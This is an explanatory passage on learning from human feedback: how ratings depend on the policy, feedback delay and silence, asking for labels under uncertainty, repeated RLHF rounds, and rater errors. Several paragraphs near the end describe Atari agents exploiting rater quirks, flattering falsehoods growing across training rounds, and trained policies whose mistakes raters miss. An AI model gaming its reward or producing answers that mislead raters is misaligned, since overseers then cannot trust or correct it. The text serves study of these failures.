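In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. Each participant watched three attempts and rated every step from −50 to 50. The third attempt was always mediocre: the dog avoided the forbidden squares but took a detour. The first two were bad, mediocre or good, depending on the participant's group.

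The first step of the third attempt received an average rating of +9.8 after two bad attempts, −18.3 after two mediocre ones and −10.8 after two good ones. People were apparently judging whether the dog had improved.

This matters if a learner treats the ratings as a fixed reward and averages them. Suppose trainers rate this step at +9.8 early in training and −18.3 later. The average is positive if more than about 65% of the ratings come from the early period, and negative otherwise. A declining schedule could then teach the dog to take the step, and an increasing one could teach it not to, even though the trainers were equally honest in both cases. (The real ratings came from different people in each group, so this calculation assumes that one person's standards would change in the same way.)

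Comparing two clips side by side largely avoids this problem, because a change in the rater's general standard affects both clips equally. To allow for changing standards, R4 starts with several rating categories for poor clips and merges them into one as the agent improves.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles the advantage of an action:

advantage = value of the action − average value of what the policy does now

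Suppose a good action is worth 5 and a bad one is worth 1. If the policy chooses each half of the time, the good action has an advantage of 2. The advantage falls to 0.4 when the policy chooses the good action 90% of the time, and to zero when it always does. A trainer who gives feedback in proportion to the advantage will therefore gradually stop praising good behaviour as the agent learns it.

Earlier studies found that trainers give less feedback over time, though those trainers may simply have become tired. The dog experiment did not measure this decline. Either way, silence is hard to interpret, because it may mean that the agent is doing well, the trainer has no opinion, the reaction has not come yet, or nobody is watching.

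Misinterpreting a trainer's silence can undo what the agent has learned. Suppose a trainer praises a good action 80% of the time while the agent is learning it, but only 20% of the time afterwards. If the learner counts praise as 1 and silence as 0, the action's recent average falls from 0.8 to 0.2. A worse action that receives praise half the time would then have a higher average. In the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues propose, silence leaves the policy unchanged, so the agent keeps what it has learned, including any mistakes the trainer misses.

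Delay adds to the uncertainty. Human reactions typically come 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event. One robot in this research made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so a reaction would refer to an action between 6 and 24 decisions earlier.

*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) studied delay, missing feedback and early stopping with simulated observers. In a maze and a taxi game, the observer gave +1 when the agent moved closer to its target and −1 otherwise. In the tests with delay, 30% of reactions came at once, 60% one step late and 10% two steps late, so a learner that ignored the delay would have credited 70% of the feedback to the wrong step.

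In the maze, adding the observer's feedback directly to the game's reward sped up learning when there was no delay. With the delay, the agent did about as well as one that received no human feedback. Every method that used feedback learned more slowly when the chance of receiving it at each step was lower. When the observer left after 30 episodes, an agent that learned only from feedback stopped improving, while the new method, which also learned from the game's reward, kept improving.

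That recovery depended on a correct reward from the game, which RLHF usually lacks, so the agent that stopped improving is closer to RLHF. Only a separate demonstration used a real person, whose facial expressions guided a small robot car through a maze. The car learned the route although the software misread about 15% of the expressions.

### Asking only when the answer is uncertain

A developer can let the agent decide when to ask for a label. Suppose the agent will face the same choice between two options 10,000 times. If the options are close in value, the standard error of the estimated reward gap after n labels is about 2/√n. The agent could stop asking when two standard errors fall to some tolerance ε, which takes about 16/ε² labels. It then always picks the option with the higher estimated reward, and with about 95% confidence it loses no more than ε per choice.

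| Tolerance ε | Votes needed | Largest likely loss over 10,000 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100 | 4,000 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 1,000 |

Halving the possible regret therefore takes four times as many votes. If a vote costs as much as one unit of reward, the combined cost of votes and regret is lowest at a tolerance of about 0.15, which takes roughly 740 votes. If a vote costs ten units, the best tolerance is about 0.32, which takes roughly 160 votes. The best number of votes grows more slowly than the length of the task, rising only about 4.6 times when there are ten times as many choices.

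The agent can often stop much sooner because it only has to determine which option is better. If the true gap is 2, roughly ten votes are usually enough to rule out a tie. If the gap is 0.1, it takes about 1,600 votes to settle the order, although a wrong choice loses only 0.1 each time. Without a tolerance, the rule would use most of its labels on the choices that matter least.

With neural networks, the learner has no simple formula for its uncertainty, so Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the labels. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and showed raters the ones on which the models disagreed most. This changes which pairs raters compare but doesn't reduce the number of comparisons, so it tests only part of the theory.

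Choosing pairs by disagreement or uncertainty has had mixed results. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, choosing by disagreement did worse than random selection on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found no improvement and went back to random selection, which was faster. On B-Pref's four-legged walking task, however, Lee and colleagues got better results from choosing uncertain pairs than from choosing at random or for variety. When the simulated rater could declare ties, the uncertain pairs produced more of them, but the policy still earned higher returns.

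A reward model can be uncertain about a pair of clips because it was trained on too few similar ones, or because it has correctly learned that the two are nearly equal. A new label is useful in the first case but adds little in the second. Disagreement between reward models is meant to detect the first case, but models trained on similar data can all overrate the same unfamiliar behaviour. Their predictions would then agree, and the learner would not request labels for the behaviour that most needs them.

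### Repeated rounds with language models

The results from games do not transfer directly to chatbots. A language model already gives competent answers before RLHF begins, so comparing its first answers is much more useful than comparing clips of an untrained game player. The KL penalty also limits how far each round of training moves the policy.

The experiment by Razin and colleagues suggests that chatbots need fresh comparisons. Reward models fitted to the policy's own answers judged such answers more accurately, and the gains from every fitted reward model faded when training ran longer. But the experiment did not test whether a second round of labels would have helped.

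Repeated rounds also raise the question of where each round should start. A developer can go back to the original policy and train it on the updated reward, or continue from the latest policy and measure the KL penalty from there. If training reaches the optimum each time, continuing for k rounds gives

π_k(y) ∝ π_start(y) · exp((r₁(y) + r₂(y) + … + r_k(y))/β)

where r₁ to r_k are the reward models from the successive rounds. The policy therefore depends on the sum of all the rewards so far, including those that later labels have shown to be wrong.

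In the example of the bad answer at β = 1, the first round raises its share from 0.01% to 3.9%. New labels then correct its fitted reward from 6 to −2. If the developer restarts training from the original policy, the share falls to about 0.001%. If the developer continues from the latest policy, the two rewards add up to 4 and the share only falls to 0.54%. Two more rounds with the corrected reward are then needed to return it to its original level.

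Continuing from the previous round's policy also strengthens the optimisation. If the reward model stays the same, ten rounds at β = 1 give the same policy as one round at β = 0.1. In the earlier flattery example, the fitted reward is 0.4 higher for a flattering falsehood, and the original policy produces one 20% of the time. One round at β = 1 raises this to 27%, five rounds to 65% and ten rounds to 93%. Restarting from the original policy each time would keep it at 27%.

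Going back to the original policy also limits how far the policy can move towards good answers that were rare at first, so it isn't always better. Continuing from the current policy can also average out some errors. If every round adds the same correct signal and an independent error, the total signal grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the total error grows only with the square root of that number.

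### Which errors a higher rate can correct

Faster labeling reduces the effect of random errors only if it increases the total number of labels. If raters flip 20% of their votes at random, collecting the same number of labels in half the time does not make the estimate more precise or restore the reward gaps that the flips have shrunk. Ibarz and colleagues observed mistakes in 5–10% of their human labels. In simulations, error rates of that size did little harm in most games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare and each informative label matters more.

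Collecting labels at a higher rate helps most with gaps in coverage, provided that the new labels cover the current policy's behavior. The sooner raters see a new exploit, the less time training has to strengthen it. A long delay can cancel this benefit. If human labels arrive every 1.2 million steps, doubling the number in each batch still leaves the reward model unchanged between batches.

Systematic errors remain even when raters label clips throughout training, because raters make the same mistake about the new behaviour. This happened with the human raters in the Atari experiments. In Montezuma's Revenge, the rater penalised deaths, which do not lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the rater cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so it was sometimes worth dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. More labels of the same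 kind would have taught these preferences more precisely. Some of this behaviour was an error only when measured by the game's score, since it matched what the rater wanted.

Requesting feedback only when uncertain does not help with such errors either. In the flattery example, where 60% of raters prefer the falsehood, a learner with a tolerance of 0.4 would stop requesting feedback after about a hundred votes and keep the wrong answer.

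New labels can be less accurate than old ones, because training may have made the policy's mistakes harder to spot. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters misjudged more than half of the answers the policy gave after training on the task-specific reward, so new labels from them under the same time limit would have been mostly wrong.
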